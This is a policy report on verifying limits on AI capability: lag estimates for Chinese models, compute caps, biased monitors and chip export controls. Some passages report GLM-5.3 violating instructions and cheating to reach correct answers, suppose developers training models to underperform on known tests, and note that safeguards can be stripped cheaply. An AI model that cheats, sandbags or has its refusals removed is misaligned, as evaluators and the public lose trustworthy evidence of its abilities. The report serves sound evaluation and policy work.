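A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds at it half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, then measures the lag by how much earlier the leading American models reached the same ability.

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It estimated a lag of about eight months, while DeepSeek's own figures suggested only about two. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that DeepSeek could not have trained on. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a well-known public set of science questions, they scored 90% and 96%.

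UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from July 2026, covers only the cyber ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The first test had 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could solve to ones that need ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. The second test, "The Last Ones", was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

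| Evaluation in 2026 | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind overall |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months behind overall, 4 on cyber |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 4 months behind on short cyber tasks, almost 7 on the long attack |
| UK AISI, July | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months behind on short cyber tasks, more than 7 on the long attack |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July | Kimi K3 | No lag given; ahead of GLM-5.2, well behind the best American models |

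UK AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. That range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the long attack, DeepSeek's model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best at cyber tasks even when it was released. UK AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and cannot tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or planning ability. It also warns against drawing conclusions about anything other than cyber.

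A lag of a few months can hide a large difference in ability. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best American models of February on cyber tasks, but in April Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% and Mythos Preview at 57%. Other tests can make the gap look small. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports an analyst's finding that the best Chinese model was only 3% behind on LiveBench, a general benchmark. Both leading models scored above 80, and scores tend to bunch together when a test is too easy for the best models.

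CAISI most recently assessed a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, on 17 September 2026. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, CAISI concluded that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. Anthropic then published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. That would put GLM-5.3 about four months behind Mythos Preview on this measure.

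That figure calls for caution, partly because Anthropic competes with Z.ai. When the security firm Irregular also tested GLM-5.3, the model succeeded at multistage attacks, but *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it also violated instructions and cheated to reach correct answers. A model that cheats on a test may lack the skill the test is meant to measure, although Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws. Results also depend heavily on the test setup. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the best American models reached the highest level of ExploitBench on about 20 of 41 tasks (49%), whereas Anthropic's figure for Mythos Preview comes to 14%. The evaluators must have used different models, settings or definitions of success.

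By November, assessments were mixed. The House Homeland Security Committee argued that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in cyber capabilities, while Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that tighter controls could widen the general gap to as much as nine months.

### The gap between tested and possible performance

All these results depend on how hard the evaluators tried. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a short formatting instruction that Z.ai recommends. UK AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance and believes it slightly underestimated them. Someone who wants to misuse a model may spend months writing better instructions, connect it to specialised tools or train it further.

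A model's refusals can also hide an ability. For its capability tests, CAISI switched off the external filters on the American models but left every model's trained tendency to refuse in place. Users who have the weights can remove that tendency. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing. The relevant test for a capability limit is therefore one run on the model after its tendency to refuse has been removed.

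A test can miss an ability that a model shows only some of the time. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" in one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that another ten attempts would all fail, and evaluators could then have concluded that it could not complete the attack. Kimi K3 would arguably violate the rule in the running example, but the rival could reply that one success in ten is not enough to count as a violation and that the practice network had no defenders. A capability limit therefore has to specify how often a model may succeed, with what budget and against what target.

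The tests of Chinese models also took place while their developers wanted high scores. Z.ai and DeepSeek publish weights and advertise their results to attract users. Under a capability limit, a developer would benefit from low scores. It could train a model to do badly on tasks that resemble known tests, or stop publishing weights. The House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Even a short delay in publishing weights prevents outsiders from running a model themselves during that time. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

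Test results within the limit may not reassure an enforcer that worries about hidden models. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, observes that evaluations have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, yet people in Washington still ask whether China has a secret advantage that benchmarks miss. She attributes much of this suspicion to anxiety and selective evidence. That explanation is plausible now, while Chinese companies have commercial reasons to release their best work. It would be less convincing under a treaty, which would give the rival a reason to hide its best models.

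### How algorithmic progress erodes a compute cap

Since capabilities are so hard to test, an enforcer might cap training compute and hope that this also caps capability. How long that works depends on how fast better algorithms raise what each FLOP achieves. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a run of size *C* after *t* years does what a run of *C* × *g*^*t* did at the start. With a threefold yearly gain and a cap of 10^24 FLOP:

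- after one year, a permitted run does what 3 × 10^24 FLOP did before;
- after two years, it does what 9 × 10^24 FLOP did before.

At this rate, a developer that obeyed the draft treaty's ban could match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months, although R1 took roughly four times the permitted compute. To hold constant what developers can achieve under the cap for two years, the treaty would have to lower the cap to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. A violator could reach the lower cap in 100 days with a little over 30 H100s, instead of the 290 needed to reach the current one.

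Published estimates of the rate vary widely. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computing needed to reach a given accuracy in recognising images halved every 16 months, a gain of 1.7 times a year. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated a halving time of 8 months, or a gain of 2.8 times a year. Its 95% interval runs from 5 to 14 months, or gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. After two years at the slowest of these rates, a 10^24 run could match what would have taken about 3 × 10^24 at the start. At the fastest, it could match what would have taken 28 × 10^24.

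These are averages over past models, and they measure accuracy in recognising images or predicting text rather than the ability to attack a network. The rival might also progress more slowly than the average, because finding better methods takes experiments that need chips. But a cap on its chips would not stop it from using research that other countries publish. Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification.

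Large improvements can also come without a new base model. Developers first train a base model on a huge body of text, then improve it with further training on particular tasks, known as post-training. Z.ai stated that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026). The two models would have looked the same under a treaty that counted only the first stage of training.

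### How distillation weakens the link further

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. The method is common and often legitimate, for instance when a company makes a small, cheap version of its own large model. It undermines a compute cap because the cap counts only the computing used by the developer doing the distillation, not the much larger effort another developer put into building the stronger model.

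In a statement on 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from advanced American models on a large scale, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee says the developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of proxies, intermediaries that hide where a request comes from. The committee believes that much of China's apparent progress depends on this extraction.

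The comparison between chips and results is at least consistent with that claim. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts Chinese models about six and a half months behind, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would take about two and a half years to make up a sixteenfold difference. This calculation is crude because it uses a country's total computing power in place of the size of its largest training run. Skilled researchers and published methods would also narrow the gap, so the comparison cannot show how much distillation contributed.

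Distillation may also transfer some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did relatively poorly on cyber tasks. This may be because American companies block many requests for attack code, leaving few such answers to copy. If so, a distilled model's high general score would be a poor guide to the specific ability a treaty forbids.

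A monitor watching the rival's data centres would see little sign of distillation, because the questions sent to the stronger model and the answers it returns are ordinary text. The company that runs the stronger model is better placed to detect it, since it can look for groups of accounts that send unusually many similar questions. But it may trace those accounts only to a reseller or a rented server in a third country, whose government would then have to identify the customer.

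## How a monitor's own interests change what it reports

A government asked to identify the customer behind those accounts may prefer not to, because the reseller pays taxes and employs people in its country, while the company that lost its secrets is foreign. Every third party that monitors for an enforcer has interests like these, and they influence what it looks for, what it passes on and how strongly it words its report. A monitor's bias is the difference between the response it wants and the response the enforcer would choose if the enforcer knew the same facts. Economists and political scientists have built several models of advice from biased parties. The models differ on how useful such advice is, mainly because they assume different things about what the adviser can forge and what the listener can check.

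### Six distortions

The neighbour in the running example could exaggerate to get the enforcer to punish the rival, perhaps because of a border dispute. Having found 15,000 undeclared H100-equivalents, it could report 40,000, or it could describe a bitcoin mine as a data centre. It could also exaggerate by leaving out doubt, for example by reporting that the factory holds chips when an informant said only that it "might".

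A neighbour that sells the rival food and electricity has the opposite interest, because an embargo would ruin its exporters. It may also fear retaliation from the rival, as the nearest target. For either reason, it could find the converted factory and not report it.

The neighbour has little incentive to search thoroughly, because the search takes its officers' time and puts its informants at risk, while most of the benefit goes to the enforcer. Suppose that one of the 50 buildings left unexplained by the electricity records contains hidden chips. Officers who visit ten at random have an 80% chance of missing the site, and they could then truthfully report that they found nothing.

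The rival, or a dealer who supplies it, can also pay for a favourable report. Bribing one customs officer may be enough, so the neighbour's government need not know. *A strategic theory of effective monitoring arrangements for international institutions* (Sanchez and Urpelainen, 2014) describes how this happens under the Basel Convention, a treaty that restricts exports of hazardous waste. Italian customs seized 7,400 tons of illegal waste leaving the country in 2011. The criminal networks behind such shipments bribe or blackmail the people who check the cargo and its papers, and smuggled chips go through the same kinds of checks.

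A client that receives money, weapons or attention because a neighboring rival is dangerous has a reason to want the danger to last, which is different from wanting the rival punished. The client would lose that support if the enforcer concluded that the rival was complying, or if the enforcer acted decisively and ended the danger. Its reports may therefore stay alarming and inconclusive for years.

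A neighbour monitoring a rival may use its access to advance its own AI programme. If a source in the rival's laboratory is passing it training methods as well as test results, a report that led the rival to close the laboratory would end the supply. The neighbour then has a reason to report late, or to report only the sites from which it learns nothing. A host government could similarly audit foreign data centres strictly and its own national champion leniently. It might also ask the enforcer for restricted chips or detection software, saying they are for monitoring, and put them to other uses.

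Monitors that exaggerate or keep a threat alive for their own benefit mostly cause false alarms, while those that stay silent, make little effort or collude cause missed violations. Different parts of one government can distort reports in different ways. A neighbouring state's army may want its rival punished while its trade ministry wants the border open, so the report the enforcer receives depends partly on which of them wrote it.

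### When the enforcer has only the monitor's word

The standard model of biased advice comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender who knows the facts sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The message is what economists call cheap talk, meaning that sending it doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff and the receiver cannot check it.

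In the running example, let the severity of the rival's violation be a number *s* between 0 (full compliance) and 1 (the worst case), with every value equally likely. The neighbour knows *s* and the enforcer does not. The enforcer wants a response *r* that matches the severity, and its loss is (*r* − *s*)². The neighbour wants a response 0.1 stronger than the enforcer does, so its loss is (*r* − *s* − 0.1)².

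Exact figures cannot survive in this situation. If the enforcer took them at face value, the neighbour would add 0.1 to each. Once the enforcer learned to subtract 0.1, the neighbour would add 0.2, and so on. But the neighbour can credibly say something vaguer, such as "minor" when the severity is below some cut-off *c* and "serious" when it is above:

1. An enforcer that hears "minor" knows only that *s* lies between 0 and *c*, so it responds with the average, *c*/2. If it hears "serious", it responds with (1 + *c*)/2.
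2. When the severity is exactly *c*, the neighbour must be indifferent between the two words. Otherwise it would use the wrong word for cases near the cut-off.
3. At that point its ideal response, *c* + 0.1, must lie halfway between the two responses, so *c* + 0.1 = (1 + 2*c*)/4.
4. Solving this gives *c* = 0.3, with responses of 0.15 and 0.65.

A third message is impossible because the same indifference condition makes each range wider than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Three ranges would need a total width of at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the scale is only 1 long. For a general bias *b*, the cut-off between two messages is 0.5 − 2*b*. This falls to zero at *b* = 0.25, so at that bias or above, the enforcer can learn nothing from what the neighbour says.

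The table shows the most informative outcome at several levels of bias. Its last column compares the enforcer's average squared error with what that error would be if the enforcer heard nothing.

| Bias | Messages the enforcer can believe | Cut-offs | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 27% |
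| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0% |

The equal ranges and round numbers are specific to this example, but Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, the sender effectively reports only which range the truth lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof that such outcomes exist, without changing the theorem. Crawford and Sobel also showed that, under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. Even so, both sides could fail to reach the informative outcome, because there is always another in which the sender's words are random and the receiver ignores them.

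The neighbour suffers from its own lack of credibility. At a bias of 0.1, its average loss is about 0.041 and the enforcer's is 0.031. If the neighbour could commit to telling the truth, its loss would fall to 0.01 and the enforcer's to zero. Even without that commitment, the enforcer could reduce its own loss to 0.01 by letting the neighbour choose the response, provided the bias really was no larger than 0.1.

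Some intelligence reporting is close to cheap talk. If the neighbour passes on the judgement of an informant it will not name, the enforcer has nothing to test. A precise estimate, say 57,300 H100-equivalents, may then be no more informative than the word "serious". But the cheap-talk model leaves out much of what makes reports useful. It covers a single exchange, so nobody can lose a reputation, and it assumes that the enforcer knows the size and direction of the bias. It also gives the enforcer no way to check reports, whereas an enforcer with satellites can at least see whether the factory exists.

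### Reports against the monitor's leaning

In the example above, "minor" is more informative than "serious" because it narrows the severity to a range 0.3 wide rather than 0.7. The neighbour wants a strong response, so the enforcer has more reason to believe it when it recommends a weak one.

*The value of biased information* (Calvert 1985) builds a model of political advice around this idea. Advisers in the model recommend each course of action with some probability, and a biased adviser recommends its favourite more often than the facts warrant. In an invented example, the enforcer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the rival is violating the limit. It can ask an even-handed monitor, which is right 80% of the time whether or not the rival is complying, or a hostile one, which reports nearly every real violation but also accuses a compliant rival 60% of the time.

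| Monitor | Reports a violation when there is one | Reports a violation when there is none | Chance of a violation after an accusation | Chance of a violation after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| Hostile | 99% | 60% | 41% | 1% |

The hostile monitor is right only 58% of the time overall. But suppose the enforcer will relax its controls only if the chance of a violation falls below 5%. An all-clear from the hostile monitor reduces that chance to 1%, which is low enough for the enforcer to relax them. The even-handed monitor can never change the decision, because its all-clear still leaves the chance at 10%.

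This explains why, as Calvert found, a rational decision-maker should in some reasonable circumstances prefer advice from people who share its leanings, even if that advice is no easier to get and has no value in itself. An enforcer already inclined to punish gains most from a monitor also inclined to accuse, because only that monitor's all-clear would be strong enough evidence to change the enforcer's mind. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies the argument to foreign policy, where an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to the harm a proposal would do.

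A small doubt about the hostile neighbour's motives is enough to remove most of the value of its surprising all-clear. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the neighbour has made a secret trade deal with the rival and will report no violation whatever it finds. The chance of a violation after an all-clear then rises from 1% to about 9%, and the enforcer should keep its controls.

Another limit, which Kydd (2003) points out in *Which Side Are You On?*, is that Calvert's advisers don't act strategically. They report from fixed habits and never choose whether to tell the truth. This fairly describes an intelligence service whose analysts have distrusted the rival for decades and need little evidence to accuse it, but not a government that works out how the enforcer will respond to each report before sending it.

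### Evidence the monitor can withhold but not forge

Monitors often send evidence as well as claims. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies the opposite extreme from cheap talk, in which interested parties can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. In that case, a decision-maker who is suspicious enough can do surprisingly well.

Suppose the neighbour trades with the rival and wants the rival cleared. Its officers have been inside ten suspicious buildings, and for any building without chips they can provide a recording that cannot be forged. The enforcer announces that it will treat every building without a recording as a hidden data centre. The neighbour now has a reason to send a recording of each chip-free building, so the ones it leaves out are exactly those that contain chips. If the neighbour were hostile to the rival, the enforcer would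 instead assume that a building had no chips until it saw proof of them. In both cases the enforcer learns which buildings contain chips, even though the neighbour is biased.

But the enforcer has to know which way the monitor is biased and what evidence it could have produced. Milgrom and Roberts find that a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need competing informants. Competition is not generally enough to protect a decision-maker who lacks those qualities, though it can be if the informants' interests are sufficiently opposed.

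An enforcer usually does not know what its monitor has seen, so a monitor can hide a violation by staying silent, as if it had never looked. Suppose a building has a 30% chance of containing chips, and a neighbour would share a recording from inside only if it showed no chips. If the enforcer knows that the neighbour has been inside, silence proves that there are chips. If there is only a 50% chance that the neighbour went in, silence raises the chance of chips from 30% to about 46%, because even if the building had no chips, there would be no recording half the time. An honest intelligence service may also withhold a recording to protect the officer who made it, and an enforcer that always treats silence as proof of chips would then be wrong about a building that has none.

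Escudé (2023) studies a sender who gathers evidence in secret and has only a limited ability to misreport it. In equilibrium, the receiver is as sceptical as possible and learns everything the sender has discovered. If a monitor worked under these conditions, its bias would affect what it chose to investigate. For example, the trading neighbour would send its officers to buildings it expected to be empty.

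Most intelligence falls between words that nobody can check and evidence that nobody can forge. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models this middle case, in which a sender can lie but faces a penalty for doing so. The penalty varies with the kind of claim. If a neighbour reports the address of a hidden data centre, the enforcer can photograph the site. Forged electricity bills have to match heat images and the capacity of the local substation. A false chip serial number is risky because the enforcer can check it against the manufacturer's records. But the neighbour can make up an informant's account of who uses the chips with little danger of exposure. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, includes messages with and without a penalty for lying in one model and finds that, as the penalty becomes very small, the outcome approaches that of pure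 cheap talk. A dossier with one genuine photograph and twenty unverifiable statements may therefore be worth little more than the photograph.

Dziuda's *Strategic Argumentation* describes a situation even closer to an intelligence dossier. An expert who may be biased holds a set of arguments, and the decision-maker can verify each one but cannot tell how many there are. In every equilibrium, the biased expert exaggerates in favour of its preferred option but does not suppress all the unfavourable arguments, probably because a completely one-sided report would make it look biased. A hostile neighbour may similarly admit that one of the five sites it reported as suspect turned out to be a paper mill. The admission makes the report look fair, but it does not show that the neighbour has disclosed everything else.

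### Collusion between the monitor and the monitored

The models so far assume that the monitor and the restricted actor do not make deals with each other. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) drops that assumption. His model has a principal, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor in between who sees more of the agent's work than the principal does. In export controls, the enforcer would be the principal, a data-centre operator the agent and a local inspector the supervisor.

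Tirole's main example is an engineer who samples a worker's output and reports how many pieces are faulty. If the principal can see every payment, it pays the engineer a fixed wage. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, so the principal gets honest reports and can reward the worker according to them. But if the worker can pay the engineer in secret, both gain when the engineer reports fewer faults than they found and they share the worker's extra reward. In the extreme case, where the principal observes only that the pieces arrived, it would not hire an engineer because the reports would be useless.

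AI chips are valuable enough that a dealer and a customs officer can both gain from a bribe. Suppose an honest report would lose a dealer 758 smuggled H100s, worth about $24 million. The officer thinks there is a 10% chance that someone will discover the bribe, in which case he would lose his career and his freedom, a loss he values at $5 million. His expected loss is $500,000, so any bribe between $500,000 and $24 million leaves both men better off. His fixed salary doesn't deter him, because he receives it whichever report he files.

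Tirole expects most hidden rewards to take forms other than money. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in French state enterprises usually sided with their workers and that it was very hard to learn about the workshops from them. Tirole also argues that long relationships make collusion easier, because each side can return favours over time. This is awkward for an enforcer, because a local official who knows a data centre well enough to notice something wrong has probably dealt with its managers for years.

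A monitor may also collude before it has anything to report. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes paying a supervisor to misrepresent what it found from paying it to stop looking. The second kind leaves no false report to expose, because an inspector paid to stay away from a warehouse can truthfully say that he knows of no violation there.

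Two of Tirole's assumptions make the problem look worse than it need be. First, his supervisor cares only about income, whereas some officials would refuse a bribe because they fear the rival or take their duties seriously. Second, in his extreme case the principal has no information beyond the supervisor's report. He notes that if the principal can observe a result connected with the true quality of the work, it can tie the supervisor's reward to that result. For example, an enforcer may later find the missing chips another way, such as through a captured server. Such a discovery is unlikely for small sites, however, so the extreme case is close to the truth for them.

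### Monitors that fear the response

A monitor that takes no bribes may still hide a violation because of how the enforcer would respond. Sanchez and Urpelainen build their theory of treaty monitors around three questions: whether the monitor can profit from colluding, what follows if it reveals a violation, and how likely others are to catch it if it colludes or neglects its work. In their theory, a monitor that values cooperation has an incentive to keep a violation secret if it expects the response to damage that cooperation. They conclude that institutions can get better monitoring by avoiding "ruthless sanctions".

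The same logic applies to individual advisers. *Competence and Advice* (Denisenko, Hafer and Landa, 2024) uses the example of an ambassador who withholds what he knows because of how the leader would use it. The ambassador may share all the leader's goals but distrust the leader's judgement. A neighbour that distrusted the enforcer's judgement in this way would be hard to identify, since its public statements about the rival would match the enforcer's.

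A harsher penalty can deter less if it makes the monitor less willing to report violations. For example, if the enforcer's only response is an embargo that would cost the rival $10 billion, and the neighbour monitoring the rival fears the embargo so much that it reports only one violation in ten, the rival expects to lose $1 billion by cheating. If the penalty were $2 billion and the neighbour reported nine violations in ten, the rival would expect to lose $1.8 billion. These figures are invented, and the argument fails if the enforcer has other ways to detect the violation or if the neighbour would report it regardless of the penalty.

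Kydd's model of mediation gives a reason to doubt that a monitor with no stake in the dispute would avoid these problems. In the model, one side in a dispute holds what it wants and is deciding whether to offer the other side a concession. It does not know whether the other side would fight without one. A mediator with some private information advises the side making this decision. In Kydd's numerical example, the chance that the other side is willing to fight starts at 50%, and the mediator's information raises it to 60% or lowers it to 40%.

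If the mediator cares only about avoiding war, it will always say that the opponent is ready to fight. Whether or not that is true, saying it persuades the listener to concede more, which lowers the risk of war. The listener understands this and ignores the mediator. To be credible, the mediator must also want the listener to keep as much as possible, so that it would admit it if the opponent were bluffing. A mediator that wanted to avoid concessions at almost any risk of war would call every threat a bluff, so there is a limit to how strongly it can favor the listener and remain credible, but Kydd finds that this limit is fairly high.

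Kydd illustrates the model with two cases. In 1982 Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, truthfully warned Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. They knew he sympathised with Britain and did not believe him. In 1999 a Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, helped persuade Serbia to accept NATO's terms, and Kydd attributes his success to Russia's known sympathy for Serbia. Two cases can't establish a rule, and Kydd mentions a dissenting view that Russia no longer backed the Serbian leader by then. He also cites a statistical study in which conflicts tended to last longer when the intervener was neutral than when it was biased. This fits the model, but biased interveners tend to use pressure as well as information, so the study does not isolate the effect of credibility.

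A monitor reports on compliance rather than willingness to fight, but its incentives are similar. Suppose the monitor is a neighbour of the restricted actor, and any accusation would start a crisis that harms the neighbour by 4 units. A neighbour that wants only a quiet border will always report compliance. To report honestly, the neighbour must expect a violation to harm it by more than 4 units, or it won't report real violations, and it must gain less than 4 units from seeing a rival punished, or it will accuse an innocent rival.

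Milder penalties make a monitor that fears the enforcer's response more willing to report violations, but they also make a hostile monitor more willing to make false accusations. In this example, if a gentler response means the crisis harms the neighbour by only 2, it becomes worthwhile for the neighbour to report a violation that harms it by 3, and equally worthwhile to make a false accusation that gains it 3.

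Sanchez and Urpelainen agree with Kydd that neutrality is overrated, though for a different reason. They find that monitors who care about the agreement's purpose generally do better than neutral bureaucrats because they want to uncover and reveal violations, so they work harder and have more reason to refuse bribes. In Kydd's model, the mediator already has its information, and the only question is whether the listener can believe it. His model also excludes mediators that benefit from prolonging the conflict, so it gives no reason to trust a client that wants a threat to continue.

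Kydd adds that the mediators most sympathetic to the listener may know least about the other side, which is a particular problem for intelligence. Haig understood British intentions better than the Argentines did partly because he was close to the British. Similarly, the neighbour's best sources on the rival may be the traders, officials and relatives across the border who also give it a reason to protect the rival.

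### Warnings that fit the monitor's leaning

Research on biased advice mostly implies that a listener should trust messages that go against the adviser's interests. This is little help to an enforcer when a monitor that wants a strong response finds a real violation, because the monitor would have given the same warning without one. Fang and Stone (2012), in *International Organizations as Policy Advisors*, identify a situation in which such a warning can still persuade the enforcer.

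In their model, an international organisation receives imperfect information about whether there is a crisis and sends the government a public message. The government can then choose a policy itself or hand the decision to a domestic expert, who has better information. All three want the policy to fit the facts, but only the government bears the cost of changing it, so the organisation tends to favour more action than the government does.

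Suppose the organisation's information is right 70% of the time and the expert's is right 90% of the time. A completely wrong policy carries a loss of 1, and a full change of policy adds a loss of 0.6 for the government. The initial chance of a crisis is 50%. The government would then delegate to an expert it trusted if it believed a warning, and would do nothing if it believed an all-clear.

Suppose the organisation sees no sign of a crisis. If it says so, the government does nothing, which is wrong 30% of the time, so the organisation's expected loss is 0.3. If it raises a false alarm, the expert takes over and is wrong only 10% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.1. So the organisation prefers to raise the alarm whatever it sees. The government knows this, so it disregards all the organisation's warnings, including the true ones.

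Next, suppose there is a 40% chance that the expert is an activist who will order a full change of policy regardless of the facts. When the organisation's information points to no crisis, such a change will be wrong 70% of the time. The expected loss from a false alarm is now 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.34, more than 0.3, so the organisation tells the truth when it sees no crisis. This holds whenever the chance of an activist exceeds one third. The government can therefore believe a warning, and at these values it still finds it worthwhile to delegate after one, despite the risk of an activist.

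Fang and Stone show that this makes the organisation's warnings credible only when the domestic expert may be too eager to act. If the expert is unbiased, or may be biased towards doing nothing, the organisation risks nothing by raising a false alarm, so its warnings lose their value. The organisation has to be more moderate than the expert. They cite China's response to climate reports as a case where warnings helped raise the standing of domestic experts. The example illustrates the mechanism, but it cannot show that fear of activist experts made the reports credible.

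The neighbour in the running example could be in the organisation's position. Suppose the enforcer's president responds to an alarm by handing the matter to a sanctions office or a military command known for overreacting. The neighbour would like some action against the rival, but an unnecessary blockade would hurt its own ports. It therefore has a reason to raise the alarm only when it believes the evidence, and the president can take its warning more seriously. This works only if the neighbour expects the alarm to bring in officials it distrusts, and its warning would be less convincing if the matter went to a cautious committee instead.

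The mechanism does not work for every biased monitor. The international organisation in the model dislikes policies that are too strong or too weak, and its preferences differ from the government's only because it does not bear the burden of changing policy. A neighbour that wants the rival punished whether or not it has cheated would welcome an overreaction, so the mechanism does not make its warning more credible.

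## Southeast Asian governments and American AI chips, 2025–2026

The United States restricts which AI chips Chinese companies can have, but many of the chips that worry American officials are in Southeast Asian data centres. The officials cannot search a warehouse or demand a customer list there, so they need local governments to do it, including those of Singapore and Malaysia, which trade with China.

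### How Chinese companies got computing power abroad

As BIS tightened export controls on China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear among the ten largest importers of advanced American AI chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) connects the two developments and describes three ways a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could still get computing power: having chips smuggled in through a third country, renting time on chips in someone else's data centre, or designing its own chip and having a foreign factory make it.

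Smuggling chips was always illegal, but the law on renting them was much less clear. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if the chips are "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026), BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the rule covers such companies' foreign subsidiaries. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not buy the chips without a licence, but a company headquartered in Malaysia could, and the rule did not expressly forbid it to rent them to Chinese customers.

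BIS had encouraged the view that renting computing capacity was lawful. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier guidance that a provider of computing capacity falls outside the export regulations because it ships nothing to the user. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over access through the cloud, which suggests that it believed it lacked that power. Congress has not passed the bill.

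Renting chips abroad leaves customs officers little to find, because the chips don't move. In one reported case, engineers from a Chinese company took 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysian data centres equipped with American chips, to develop AI models there and bring them back to China, according to Mondaq's *Post-Recission*. Malaysia's trade ministry said in June 2025 that it was examining media reports of a Chinese company training models in the country. If the company was only renting the chips, it may not have broken any law being enforced at the time.

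BIS now says much of this renting was always illegal. In the text accompanying its November 2026 rule, it states that "for an entity" has always covered chips whose exclusive or primary remote user is a Chinese company, where "primary" means using more than half of the data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS wants companies that broke the requirement to come forward voluntarily.

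The older 50% test measures the share of a data centre's computing power that a Chinese company rents, while the new threshold of 12 million TPP measures the total amount. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 of them to a Chinese company. Because that is 60% of its computing power, on BIS's reading the exporter needed a licence from the start, although 600 H100s come to only 9.5 million TPP. Suppose another data centre has 10,000 H100s and rents 2,000 to the same company. That is only 20%, below the older test's 50%, but it comes to about 32 million TPP and now requires a licence.

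| How a Chinese company gets computing power | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips for use in China | Licence required and normally refused; from January 2026, case-by-case review for chips such as the H200 | Unchanged |
| Buying chips through a foreign subsidiary | Licence required since November 2023 | Unchanged |
| Smuggling chips through a third country | Illegal | Illegal, with new licences for shipments to five countries |
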